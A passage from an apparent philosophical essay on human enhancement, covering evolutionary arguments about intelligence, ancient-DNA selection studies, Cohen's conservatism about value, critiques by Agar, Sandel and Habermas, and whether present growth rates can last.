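generations. With an advantage of 10 per cent, a variant goes from one copy in 10,000 to half of all copies in 92 generations, or 2,300 years. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent it needs 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, which is about as long as our species has existed. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, give these figures for a recessive variant, one that helps only people who inherit it from both parents. The figures actually fit a variant that helps with a single copy. A recessive one would take about a thousand times longer, because hardly anyone has two copies of a rare variant. Selection has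 therefore had time to find large improvements, but not necessarily small or recessive ones.

### A test for proposed enhancements

Bostrom and Sandberg turn the argument into a procedure. For any proposed enhancement, they ask "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" and accept three kinds of answer.

The trade-offs that shaped human evolution have changed. Blood that clots quickly saved people who were often wounded, but it also blocked more blood vessels. Wounds are now rarer, so some people benefit from low-dose aspirin, which reduces clotting.

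Another answer is that evolution favours something other than what we value. A hunter-gatherer with unusual compassion might have spared an enemy who later came back and killed him. Selection would have worked against such compassion, but we may want more of it. Anyone who gives this answer has to name the harm that the trait would probably do to survival or reproduction, and judge it acceptable. If we can't think of any such harm, there may be a hidden one. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) mention that mice engineered to have better memories also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

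The remaining answer is that evolution could not produce the improvement. Some traits are biologically impossible, such as a titanium skeleton. Others have had too little time to spread. The ability to digest milk in adulthood has been spreading for 5,000 to 10,000 years, and only about 35 per cent of adults have it. Sometimes each small step towards an improvement is harmful. We might be healthier with no appendix, but a smaller one is more likely to become infected, so selection can't gradually eliminate it.

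Inheritance itself can also stand in the way. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant resist malaria, while people with two copies have a serious blood disease. Suppose that, where malaria is common, the chance of surviving to have children is 0.9 with no copy, 1 with one copy and 0.1 with two. Selection then settles at the point where the variant's share of all copies is

$$q = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9} = 0.1$$

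At that point 81 per cent of people have no copy, 18 per cent have one and 1 per cent have two, and the average chance of survival is 0.91. It would be 1 if everybody had exactly one copy, but a quarter of the children of two carriers inherit two copies and another quarter inherit none. Selection has reached a stable point that is not the best one, and doctors could raise that average by choosing embryos with one copy.

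If one of the three answers fits, Bostrom and Sandberg give the enhancement a green light, which removes one reason to expect failure but doesn't replace clinical trials. If we understand the evolutionary history and none of the answers fits, we should expect the enhancement to backfire. If we don't understand the history, we should be very cautious. If several histories are plausible, we should weigh them by their probability.

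### Heart size and intelligence

Bostrom and Ord use heart size as an example of a trait that evolution has probably set well. They list four conditions under which the evolutionary argument would succeed, and think that heart size may well meet all four but that cognitive ability does not.

| Condition | Heart size relative to body size | General intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| It plays the same role as in the Stone Age | Yes, it pumps blood | No, we now need to read, calculate and concentrate on abstract material |
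| Its trade-offs are unchanged | Probably | No, food is plentiful and surgeons can deliver large babies |
| Selection had enough time to find the best value | Probably | Doubtful, if improvement needs several mutations at once |
| It serves our welfare as it served reproduction | Largely | No, we also value understanding for its own sake |
| Verdict | Leave it alone | Improvement is possible |

The contrast is real but less sharp than it appears in the table. Selection favours a heart that lasts until a person's children, and perhaps grandchildren, can manage alone, but someone who hopes to reach 95 might want one that lasts longer. "General intelligence" is also too broad to judge as a whole. Bostrom and Sandberg approve of a treatment that gives people more mental energy and makes them burn more calories, because we can see why burning more calories would once have been a disadvantage.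 They are more cautious about stimulants that replace sleep, because nobody fully understands what sleep does.

A green light shows only that evolution could have missed an improvement if there was one, not that more intelligence would be better. The three kinds of answer are so broad that an inventive person can find one for almost any proposal. The answers that biologists can check, such as the claims about food and birth, deserve the most weight.

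### What a brain costs

The brain accounts for about 2 per cent of an adult's weight and about 20 per cent of the energy the body uses. In newborns, it uses about 60 per cent. At 20 watts, an adult brain needs about 410 kilocalories a day. If consumption rises in proportion to size, a brain 10 per cent larger needs another 41 kilocalories, less than the energy in half a banana. Someone with a supermarket nearby can easily eat that much more, but a forager would have had to find the extra food every day, including in weeks when there was almost none.

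If energy was the main constraint, our ancestors' intelligence was at its best level for people who often went hungry, and the best level is now higher. But brain size explains only part of the variation in cognitive ability. Bostrom and Sandberg put the correlation between the two at about 0.33, and the 2021 update puts it at 0.4, which corresponds to only 11 to 16 per cent of the variation. Even if the whole correlation is causal, a brain one standard deviation larger than average would add only 5 or 6 IQ points.

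### Was the birth canal the limit?

According to an older view, which the anthropologist Washburn named the *obstetrical dilemma*, babies are born while their brains are still small because walking upright favours a narrow pelvis, whereas giving birth to large-brained babies favours a wide one. A human newborn's brain is 28 per cent of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43 per cent in other primates, according to *Take it to the limit*.

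In 2012, Dunsworth and colleagues proposed instead that pregnancy ends when the fetus needs more energy than its mother can supply. According to *Squatting, pelvic morphology and a reconsideration of childbirth difficulties*, they pointed out that human pregnancies are longer, and human babies larger, than we would expect from our closest relatives once we allow for the mother's size, so it is hard to call human births early. Warrener and colleagues tested whether wider pelvises make women walk and run less efficiently than men, and found no difference. If a wider pelvis has so little effect on efficiency, it isn't clear why selection would have kept the pelvis narrow.

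*There is an obstetrical dilemma* defends the older view. It agrees that human pregnancy is not unusually short, but argues that the pelvis can still limit the size of a baby's head at birth. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* notes that mothers reach their maximum sustained energy use while breastfeeding, not while pregnant, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an energy limit triggers birth. The dispute remains open, and both limits may have mattered.

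Which limit applied affects which enhancements would pass the test. If the limit was the size of the pelvis, caesarean sections have largely removed that limit. If it was how fast a mother's body can turn food into energy, plentiful food may not help much.

Neither limit alone can explain adult brain size, though. At birth, the brain has at most 30 per cent of its adult mass. An adult brain could be 10 per cent larger with no change in the newborn's head if growth after birth increased by about 14 per cent. *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* suggests that birth was already a tight fit for australopithecines, whose brains were about a third the size of ours. If so, the human brain roughly tripled despite a tight pelvis. A longer childhood was one way around the pelvic limit, and Bostrom and Sandberg note that it used to be much riskier than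 it is today.

### Thousands of small effects

Many genetic variants affect a person's intelligence, each only slightly. *Inferring intelligence of ancient people based on modern genomic studies* describes an analysis of 269,867 people that linked 12,110 variants to test scores. Together, these variants accounted for about 5.2 per cent of the differences between people. Many of them lie close together and pass from parent to child as a group, so there are fewer than 12,110 separate causes.

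Selection acts only weakly on a variant with a tiny effect, so variants that slightly lower ability can remain common for a very long time. A population may also never produce the best combination. Imagine 1,000 independent variants with equal effects, each of which half the population has. The average person has 500 of them, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 16$$

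Only about one person in seven billion would have 600 or more. Selection can't favour a combination that never occurs, but over many generations it can make the helpful variants more common, and so make the combination likely enough to appear.

This suggests that average intelligence could be higher, but it doesn't prove that the increase would be worthwhile. The same pattern would appear if an intermediate level had been best for reproduction, because selection for an intermediate level also removes small-effect variants very slowly. Nobody knows whether the effects of 600 variants would still add up as simply as those of 520 do.

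### Has selection on intelligence continued?

Ancient DNA gives a more direct view. A *polygenic score* adds up the estimated effects of the genetic variants a person carries, and researchers can track how these scores changed over time. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) used DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years. The score that predicts present-day intelligence test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago.

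This is easily misread as a gain of 11 IQ points. The 0.74 refers to the spread of the score, which predicts only a small part of the differences in ability. If the score accounts for 5.2 per cent of those differences, as in the earlier analysis, the predicted gain is

$$0.74 \times \sqrt{0.052} \times 15 \approx 2.5$$

IQ points, although variants that the score misses may have changed too.

Migration can look like selection, because newcomers may carry different variants. When Akbari and colleagues ignored population history, height appeared to show an overwhelming genetic trend, which vanished once they corrected for that history. The trends in cognitive scores remained after the correction. For the related score for years of schooling, they also found a rise when they used genetic effects measured in East Asia, where the population history is different, and a weaker rise when they used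 effects measured within families.

So something was probably under selection, but it is much less clear what, partly because nobody took intelligence tests in the Bronze Age. The variants that raise test scores overlap heavily with those that lower traits related to diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism and made the test-score variants more common as a side effect. Akbari and colleagues found no trend in the genetic score for brain volume, which is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that farming favored bigger brains.

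Other studies give a mixed picture:

- *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also reports a rising score for general cognition, in 3,244 ancient West Eurasians. But the part of the score that comes from certain regions linked to language stayed flat.
- *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* finds that scores for intelligence were level or fell slightly before farming, and warns that such scores reflect performance in a Western school system.
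- *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* finds no overall selection on variants linked to dyslexia in the past 15,000 years.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one part of the world. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) note that such studies have largely been limited to Europe. They tested for selection in five world regions, but with only 7,244 ancient and present-day people.

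If the rise reflects selection on cognitive ability, people in West Eurasia 10,000 years ago were not at the best level for reproduction. The levelling-off since then could mean that they reached a new optimum or that selection weakened. The optimum can also change over time. One variant that makes people highly vulnerable to tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3 per cent, perhaps because different diseases became common.

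In Iceland, selection during the past century lowered the average genetic score for years of schooling. This was probably because people with high scores had fewer children, for reasons unrelated to how well their lives went. The decline is therefore not good evidence that Icelanders were better off with less education. Similarly, even proof that intelligence had reached its evolutionary peak would leave open whether a higher level would be better for us.

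### Can one trait change without harming others?

The parts of a body depend on one another, so raising one trait may damage others. For example, one variant of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease in middle age but protects children against diarrhoea, and may also protect the developing brain. *Human Nature is Here to Stay*, an essay in the journal The New Atlantis, argues that enhancing desirable traits without unwanted side effects will be very difficult, if not impossible.

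In *Breaking evolution's chains*, the philosophers Powell and Buchanan (2011) reject the broader view behind this objection, that evolution is like a master engineer. In an interview quoted in The New Atlantis, Buchanan says his opponents see a person as "a delicately balanced, harmonious whole". Powell and Buchanan argue that unassisted evolution works under severe constraints and that deliberate genetic changes could remove many of them. But they find some truth in appeals to the wisdom of nature, and they want cautious rules for making such changes.

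Bostrom and colleagues reply that their test doesn't require evolution to be a good engineer. If we overrate evolution, the test will raise too many false alarms, but an enhancement that passes anyway deserves more confidence. This is a fair defence of trusting the enhancements that pass, provided the evolutionary explanation for each one is true. It also means that failing the test is weak evidence of harm wherever evolution has done a poor job.

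Human traits can't be so interdependent that every change does damage, or selection could never have altered anything. Adults in several populations became able to digest milk within a few thousand years without serious harm. It is more useful to ask which traits go with high intelligence, and the evidence there is fairly encouraging. In the long-running American and British studies of ability, higher scores rarely went with worse health. In the ancient DNA, genetic scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder fell over the same 10,000 years in which the genetic score for intelligence tests rose. If greater ability usually came with worse health, we would expect the scores for those disorders to have risen too.

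These patterns might have other causes, such as a good childhood or having few harmful mutations, either of which could improve both health and ability. They also come from combinations of genes that existing people have survived with, so they are better evidence that it is safe to give more people the variants that healthy, able people already have than that it is safe to raise anyone's intelligence beyond the present human range. The memory-enhanced mice are a more relevant warning about going beyond that range.

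## Can present human life deserve protection without being the best?

Suppose Michelangelo had carved his *David* from a unique block of stone, then realised he could recut the block into an *Eve* that everyone agreed would be even more beautiful. Few people would want him to. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, use an example like this to show that we can want to keep a thing without thinking it is the best possible. People could likewise want to keep human life roughly as it is, even if evolution left our intelligence far below its best level.

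### Cohen's case for existing things

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. This *conservatism about value* has little to do with party politics, since Cohen was a socialist. He describes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value in it. We can value it as the particular thing it is, like *David*, or because of its relation to us, as a woman may keep her own wedding dress when she could have a finer one. We value banknotes in neither way, so anyone would swap a torn ten-pound note for a new one and a coin, because the note matters only for what it can buy.

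Cohen accepts that a large enough gain can justify replacing something, although we should still regret the loss. Bader (2013), reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains Cohen's essay, writes the bias as an inequality. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing and *y* the value of its possible replacement, and let Δ(x) be the extra weight that the existing thing has because it exists. We should replace it only if

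$$y - x > \Delta(x)$$

If a statue is worth 100 and its extra weight is 20, a replacement has to be worth more than 120.

Bader thinks this leads to strange results. Suppose we could replace the statue with one worth 115 or one worth 125. We should choose the second and reject the first. But if someone makes the first by mistake, it then exists and gains its own extra weight, say 20 again. The statue worth 125 would be only 10 better, so we should keep the one worth 115.

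He also asks why we should ignore the extra weight that the replacement will have once it exists. If we count that weight in advance, the bias cancels out. If we count it only afterwards, we should dread the replacement and then be glad of it. Many parents feel that way about an unplanned child, so this second result is less strange than it sounds.

Another difficulty is that if existence gives a good thing extra weight, it might also make a bad thing count as worse. An existing prison worth −10 might then count as −15, so we should replace it with one worth −12. Once built, the new prison would count as −17, so we should replace it with one worth −14, and so on. A defender can restrict the bias to good things, but Bader asks what justifies the restriction.

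Bader thinks it is more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect than to say that they have extra value. This is clearly right for people. Nobody may kill a man to make room for someone whose life would go 21 per cent better, or even twice as well. The extra-value view fits bridges and concert halls better, since a town can reasonably demolish a pretty bridge to build a far more useful one.

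### What makes *David* worth keeping?

Pugh and colleagues suspect that history matters more than existence. Suppose Michelangelo carves *Eve* from leftover stone without touching *David*, then immediately thinks of a better statue that would have to be carved from *Eve*. Losing *Eve* would be much less serious than losing *David*, although both exist. *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as valuable for its own sake.

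Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts instead from psychology. We become attached to things in our lives, and breaking those attachments is painful, which gives us a reason to favour those things. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* treats the principle as status quo bias turned into a theory.

These explanations justify protecting different things. If the reason is history, human traits have a strong claim, because they have a longer history than any statue. A claim based on attachment lasts only as long as someone is attached. If nobody in 2300 misses having an ordinary human memory, attachment would give people then no reason to go back to one. The charge of bias is most convincing for things like the new *Eve*, which have no history and which nobody loves.

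### What remains of the reversal test?

Under the reversal test, people who reject both more and less of something must explain why the present amount is right. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) argues that Cohen's principle gives them an answer. He defines status quo bias as a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, but doesn't assume that this is always irrational. Sometimes there is a deeper reason to prefer the thing, and we have that reason only because the thing exists.

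His example is the biblical story of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives him ten more children and twice as many animals as before. Job still has reason to wish that his first children had lived. If the later children had been born first, he would have had the same reason to want to keep them. Job's preference depends on which children he already has, and it is not a mistake.

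An opponent of enhancement can similarly say that both raising and lowering human intelligence would damage something valuable that already exists, such as our ways of life. She then passes the test without claiming that the present level is the best. Nebel thinks this only partly defends her position, because the reasons for enhancement may outweigh hers. He also warns that people may use the principle to rationalise an ordinary bias.

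Cohen's principle protects existing things only if they are valuable. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move Britain's traffic to the right-hand side of the road without any cost or confusion. Many people would see no reason to refuse, and the principle gives them none unless driving on the left is valuable in itself. So an opponent of enhancement has to name something valuable that the change would destroy.

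This is hard to do for a rise of five IQ points, which might require little change in how people live, but easier for a rise of a hundred, which could make most schools, novels and professions pointless. Nebel's answer therefore helps opponents most with large changes, where the reversal test was already weak. For small changes, the story of the poisoned water suggests that attachment to the present level doesn't count for much, since few people would keep the poison just to stop intelligence from rising.

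Cohen's principle also gives the human condition no advantage over other conditions that might have existed instead. If our ancestors had become posthuman long ago, their descendants would have the same kind of reason to stay posthuman. Pugh and colleagues find this attractive because other opponents of enhancement have to explain why the particular traits that evolution produced should be special, whereas Cohen needs only the fact that we have them.

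### People, practices or a level of ability?

Almost everyone alive today will be dead in 120 years, whatever we decide about enhancement. Bader argues that if a thing will be replaced in any case, its particular value gives us no reason to regret the replacement. By the same reasoning, the particular value of people alive today gives us no reason to prefer ordinary successors to enhanced ones. To use Cohen's principle against enhancing later generations, we need something valuable that exists now and outlives individuals.

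Cohen's own candidate seems to be humanity. In a passage that Pugh and colleagues quote, he says he would not want to remove all our bad features, such as envy, partly because they belong to "the package that makes human beings the particular valuable creatures" we cherish. Pugh and colleagues reply that particular people exist, but that it is less clear that "humanity" does.

Languages, religions and universities are better candidates for protection, because they can last for centuries. A level of ability is a worse candidate, because the average person's memory span is a fact about people, like their average height, and it is odd to say that changing an average destroys something. But practices can depend on levels of ability. Adults find noughts and crosses dull because they can see how every game will end. If people could see this in chess too, a practice many of them love would disappear.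 Cohen's principle can therefore protect a level of ability indirectly, to the extent that valuable practices depend on it.

Things can also change without being lost. Cohen wants All Souls, an Oxford college, to keep its identity without staying exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues note that the college has gained electricity and plumbing and is still recognisably All Souls. A glass tower in the main quad would spoil it, even if it were built very slowly. Pugh and colleagues call a change *organic* if it keeps enough continuity of form and function to respect what was there before, though they admit that this is hard to define precisely.

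By that standard, the rise in average IQ scores over the past few generations did no damage. A policy of having only daughters, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow has discussed as a possible enhancement, would break sharply with human life as we have known it. Some enhancements would preserve valuable things that already exist, such as a drug that kept a man's hearing and memory intact for an extra 30 years. Pugh and colleagues add that Cohen's view seems to favour extending existing lives over creating new people.

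Cohen also held that justice always overrides the bias. Elsewhere he argued that society should cancel out the effects of brute luck, and being born with little talent is a clear case of bad luck. Pugh and colleagues infer that he should have supported very strong forms of genetic enhancement for people with less talent. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, sees the same conflict but keeps Cohen's appreciation of the given world and rejects his theory of equality.

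### Agar's limit on enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar gives a different kind of reason in *Humanity's End* and *Truly Human Enhancement*. He distinguishes moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or near the present human range, from radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond it. He argues that moderate enhancement can be good for people, but that radical enhancement could cut us off from much of what we value, because it depends on the kind of beings we are.

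Spectators admire a woman who runs a marathon in two hours and twenty minutes partly because they know how their own legs would feel after five miles. They would find it harder to imagine themselves in the place of a being who covered the distance in one minute. If the runner became such a being, she might lose both her interest in the race and the training partners who had shared it.

Other philosophers have defended similar ideas. Pugh and colleagues cite Robert Adams, who thinks that if our actual lives are good, we have reason to prefer them to better ones that would be "too thoroughly different" in their projects and friendships. Nebel compares being a decent philosopher with being a great basketball player. To enjoy life as a basketball player, he would need more athletic ambition and less love of philosophy, and he thinks his present attitudes can legitimately influence which life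 is better for him.

The best reply is that these reasons apply only to people who already have human attachments. A child born with posthuman abilities would have no earlier friends or projects to lose. An adult can also decide that the loss is worth it, as emigrants do when they leave a village they love.

If "moderate" means close to the abilities of people alive at the time, each generation could take another moderate step, and the result after twenty generations might be radical by our standards. Agar could instead measure every step from today's range, but people at the tenth step would have their own attachments and could ask why ours should set the limit.

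### Sandel and Habermas on designing children

Sandel objects to the attitude of people who enhance, especially parents. According to Pugh and colleagues, he thinks parental love combines accepting a child unconditionally with trying to improve the child, and that parents who choose a child's traits in advance risk giving up that acceptance. Nebel quotes a similar view from Cohen, that "the attitude of universal mastery over everything is repugnant".

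Sandel also worries that solidarity would weaken if people chose their own talents and health, because they would stop seeing these as luck and feel less obliged to share with those who had less. Insurance can break down in a similar way. Suppose one person in 100 will need treatment costing 50,000, and nobody knows who. A thousand people can insure one another for 500 each. If a test then identifies the ten who will fall ill, the other 990 have no selfish reason to keep paying, and each of the ten faces the full 50,000.

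Countries can keep such insurance going by making it compulsory, although this requires voters who still care about the unlucky. A more basic problem with accepting what is given is that smallpox and short sight are given too. Sandel allows medicine because it restores natural abilities, but this assumes that we know which natural abilities are good enough. Nebel grants that we may have some reason to accept our given natures, but adds that the habit can become excessive. For example, some oppressed people come to prefer their oppression.

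In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas argues that choosing a child's genes could undermine equality between generations. A teenager can argue with parents who made her learn the piano, and she can stop playing. If they chose her genes to make her musical, she can't undo their decision, and she could never have made a similar one about them. Habermas thinks that being designed by her parents may make it hard for her to see herself as the sole author of her life and as their equal. He accepts genetic treatment for serious diseases, because we can presume that the child would agree to it.

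One could object that chance fixes the genes of ordinary children, and nobody can argue with chance either. Habermas would answer that chance is not another person's will. But parents already make many irreversible choices before a child can object, such as which language she hears first, and we don't usually think these make her less than their equal. A better memory would also leave more lives open to her than a gift for one instrument. So Habermas's argument is strongest when parents design a child for a particular career, and much weaker when they choose an ability useful for almost any goal.

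This argument also doesn't defend the present level of ability. It applies to parents who use genetic design to make sure their child is exactly average, but not to adults who enhance themselves.

### Could posthumans have dignity?

Opponents of enhancement who want to keep humanity unchanged are often called *bioconservatives*, and many of them fear for human dignity. In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Bostrom distinguishes the fear that becoming posthuman would degrade us from the fear that posthumans would threaten people who stayed human. He argues for a concept of dignity broad enough to include many possible posthumans, so that a being could have dignity whatever its origins. He suggests that we might already seem posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, but that we have not lost our dignity through technology.

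This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a designed child would be worth less than other children. It only partly answers Habermas, because a person can have full dignity and still have a complaint about what others did to her. It also doesn't remove the second fear, because posthumans who deserve our respect might still not respect us.

*Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring* describes some critics' argument that many bioconservatives should welcome enhancement on their own principles. Political conservatives often hold that people are selfish and impulsive by nature and that moral education can't do much about it. If they are right, biological enhancement might be more effective than education.

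### Can humans judge posthuman lives?

To say that posthuman lives would be better, we need a way to compare them with ours. Bostrom borrows one from the philosopher David Lewis. On Lewis's account, something is one of your values exactly when you would want to want it if you fully knew what it was like and thought about it as clearly as you could.

A man who can't read may have no wish to read novels, and no wish to have that wish. But novels are already a value for him if he would want to want them once he knew what they were like. The condition is "want to want" rather than "want" because this excludes cravings, such as those of a smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes. Bostrom applies the same idea to posthuman life, suggesting that some of our present values may be achievable only in lives that humans can't lead, and that we may be unable to appreciate them yet. Pursuing them would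 still mean following our own values.

This partly answers Agar by showing how a radical change could serve what we already care about. But it shows only that such values may exist, and the same theory allows that there may be posthuman lives we would loathe if we knew them well. That supports exploring further, which Bostrom himself recommends doing carefully and step by step.

It is also hard to know whose judgment of posthuman pleasures would count. Fully knowing such a pleasure might require a posthuman brain, which might also bring new tastes. If a woman came to love 200-dimensional geometry after brain surgery, she might have discovered its worth, or the surgeons might simply have given her a liking for it.

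Nebel discusses a simpler case of this kind from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Erin wants to be a great dancer, fails, and deliberately trains herself to prefer painting. It may be good for her to have this preference, but it doesn't follow that a painter's life is better for her than a dancer's. For the same reason, neither posthumans' contentment nor our own would prove that one kind of life is better than the other.

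Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, thinks the comparison fails altogether. He argues that the claim that posthuman lives would be better depends on two assumptions:

- Posthumans would be enough like us for us to compare their lives with ours.
- Enough people share the values by which we would make the comparison.

Vaccari accepts that we can choose things we haven't experienced. Someone who has never tried kite-surfing can decide to do it because it is safe and fun and she likes flying, and she can state these reasons in advance. But he thinks that by the time directed evolution has produced posthumans, we have no such reasons left, and "unknowns cannot be reasons". He also examines and rejects four theories of value that Bostrom has used to support the comparison.

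Vaccari's objection is strong against confident claims about distant posthumans. It is weaker against claims about changes we can describe, such as 30 more years of good health, because these are improvements by standards most people already share. Unknowns can also give us a reason to find out more, even though we can't predict what we will find. And if we can't compare human and posthuman lives, we also can't say that posthuman lives would be worse. Vaccari points out that people who reject posthumanity as a dreadful outcome rely on the same kind of argument as its supporters.

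### Growing up as a test case

A life might be better than mine without being one I could have. Bostrom accepts that some posthumans might be so unlike us that none of us could become one and still be the same person. He compares this with an old worry about heaven, that if a soul must lose many of its earthly attributes before it is admitted, the soul that arrives might not be the person who died.

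He thinks many enhancements avoid the problem. An education can transform a person's intellectual life, and nobody thinks it ends the original person. He also suggests that a person can survive larger additions than subtractions. If her most important memories, activities and feelings remain, new abilities won't easily end her existence. But additions can crowd out existing parts of a person's life. A father who could read a novel in a second might still remember reading to his daughter each evening but no longer have the patience for it.

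Growing up shows how much change we normally accept. Suppose that each year a girl keeps 90 per cent of what remains of the memories and concerns she had when she was four. By the age of 40, she has

$$0.9^{36} \approx 0.02$$

or about 2 per cent of them. We still say that the four-year-old became the woman. If an operation removed 98 per cent of the woman's memories and concerns overnight and gave her new ones, many of us would doubt that the same person had woken up.

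One explanation is that a person survives as long as each stage of her life overlaps enough with the next. She could then survive a slow enhancement that changed her as much as growing up does. Another is that she survives as long as the same brain stays alive, so she might survive even the sudden operation. On both views, a person could survive a gradual enhancement that left her brain alive, however much it changed her.

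Growing up is a worse guide to what an adult would lose through radical enhancement. A child of four has no marriage, vocation or promises to keep, and she needs to change to have them. A woman of 40 may have all three, and she could lose most of what she cares about even if she remained the same person. That is Agar's concern, and showing that she would be the same person doesn't answer it.

### Vetoes and prices

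Some of these arguments would rule out a change however large its benefits, while others only require the benefits to be large enough.

| Argument | Veto or price? | Whom or what it protects |
|---|---|---|
| People are not replaceable | Veto on killing people to make room for better ones | Individuals |
| Cohen and Nebel | Price | Existing things and practices; a level of ability only indirectly |
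| Agar | Price, which an adult may choose to pay | People with human attachments |
| Sandel | Price | Parental acceptance and solidarity |
| Habermas | Veto, convincing mainly against designing a child for one kind of life | The designed child |
| Personal identity | Veto on imposing a change the person wouldn't survive | Individuals |

Consent matters for most of these. Doctors who enhanced a man against his will would wrong him even if he survived and became happier. Pugh and colleagues note that we can explain the wrong by the personal value he places on his own flawed nature, or simply by his rights over himself. The objection no longer applies if he asks for the enhancement.

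But a practice can disappear even if everyone consents. Suppose only 200 people speak a language. Each couple has good reasons to bring up their children in the national language instead, and after two generations nobody speaks the old one. No one has wronged anyone, but something valuable has been lost. Human ways of life could end similarly, through a long series of reasonable choices to enhance. Cohen's principle would give people a reason to keep some of those ways of life going, but not a right to stop their neighbours from choosing enhancement.

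## Can the present human condition be kept as it is?

A 40-year-old woman runs ten kilometres in 50 minutes, and for several years she has improved by a minute a year. If she wants things to stay as they are, she might mean that she wants to keep finishing in 50 minutes, which will take more and more training as she ages. She might mean that she wants to keep improving by a minute a year, which can't last, because her time would reach zero when she was 90. Or she might want to keep her present training and accept whatever times she gets.

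People who want to keep the human condition as it is could similarly mean keeping the present level of ability or the present rate of change, or doing nothing. As in the story of the poisoned water, doing nothing may not keep ability at its present level. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, points out that humans are still evolving, probably unusually fast, because their surroundings have changed so much. If those surroundings somehow stayed exactly as they are, he says, the economist Thomas Malthus would eventually be right in his 1798 argument that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Suppose one person in 100 belongs to families that double in number every generation, while everyone else's numbers stay the same. After seven generations, those families make up more than half the population and are still doubling.

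### How unusual is the present?

If we compress the Earth's history into a single year, Bostrom calculates, our species evolved less than 12 minutes ago, farming began a little over a minute ago, and the Industrial Revolution started less than two seconds ago. His population figures imply the following growth rates:

| Period | World population | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
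| 8000 BC to year 1 | 5 million to 200 million | 0.05% | 1,500 years |
| Year 1 to 1835 | 200 million to 1 billion | 0.09% | 790 years |
| 1835 to 2007 | 1 billion to 6.6 billion | 1.1% | 63 years |

At 0.05 per cent a year, a population grows by 3 or 4 per cent over a 70-year lifetime, which hardly anyone would notice. At 1.1 per cent, it more than doubles. But this growth is already slowing. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that research increasingly suggests the world's population will peak and start to fall this century.

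Income and lifespan have also changed quickly. World output per person rose almost tenfold during the twentieth century. Average life expectancy was 67 years when Bostrom wrote, perhaps three times that of our Ice Age ancestors, and has since risen to about 73. Fixing the human condition in 1900 would have kept people much poorer and shorter-lived than most are now. The argument for protecting languages and religions because of their long history doesn't apply to present incomes and growth rates, which are very recent.

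### Can growth continue at the present rate?

Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, argued that economic growth can't go on at its present rate for another ten thousand years. The writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, makes the same argument with a lower growth rate of 2 per cent a year. After 8,200 years, output would have grown by a factor of

$$1.02^{8200} \approx 3 \times 10^{70}$$

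Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's world economy. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes even more extreme figures from Hanson. If output doubles every 15 years, it grows by a factor of 10<sup>200</sup> in ten thousand years.

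Slower growth only postpones the problem. At 1 per cent a year, output reaches Karnofsky's multiple after about 16,000 years. At 0.1 per cent it takes about 160,000 years, still less time than our species has existed. If output doubled every year, it would reach that multiple in 234 years.

One could object that people can become better off without using more matter, as they do when someone writes a better song. In Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), the economist Bryan Caplan imagines a universe whose only inhabitant has a very good virtual-reality machine and is a god inside it. That person could be vastly better off than anyone today without using any more atoms.

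In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky accepts that this is conceivable and says it might involve a single experience worth 10<sup>71</sup> times as much as the world now produces in a year. Someone who didn't mind risk, and who valued her own life at about a year of world output, would then accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10<sup>71</sup> chance of that experience. If everyone who has ever lived took the same gamble, they would almost certainly all die.

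He also imagines that the best second of your life was worth a year of world output, that a whole year consisted of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy was a person enjoying such a year. Growth of 2 per cent would overtake even this total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's own figure is 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.)

He doesn't claim to have proved that such growth is impossible. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *This Can't Go On* similarly argues that most people find several world economies per atom absurd, but that their intuition doesn't establish where the physical limit is. Still, someone who expects steady growth for another 8,000 years is relying on a trend only a couple of centuries old.

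The argument rules out keeping the present rate of change forever, but it doesn't show when or how growth will end. Karnofsky thinks growth could fade out, speed up enormously before reaching its limits, or end in a catastrophe. The argument also gives no reason to think that the limit is close to our present condition. At 2 per cent a year, output would be a billion times today's after about 1,050 years, and a billion is a tiny fraction of 10<sup>70</sup>.

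### Bostrom's four futures

*The Future of Humanity* sorts the possible long-term futures into four families:

- Extinction. Humanity dies out and nothing replaces it.
- Recurrent collapse. Civilisation falls, recovers and falls again, over and over.
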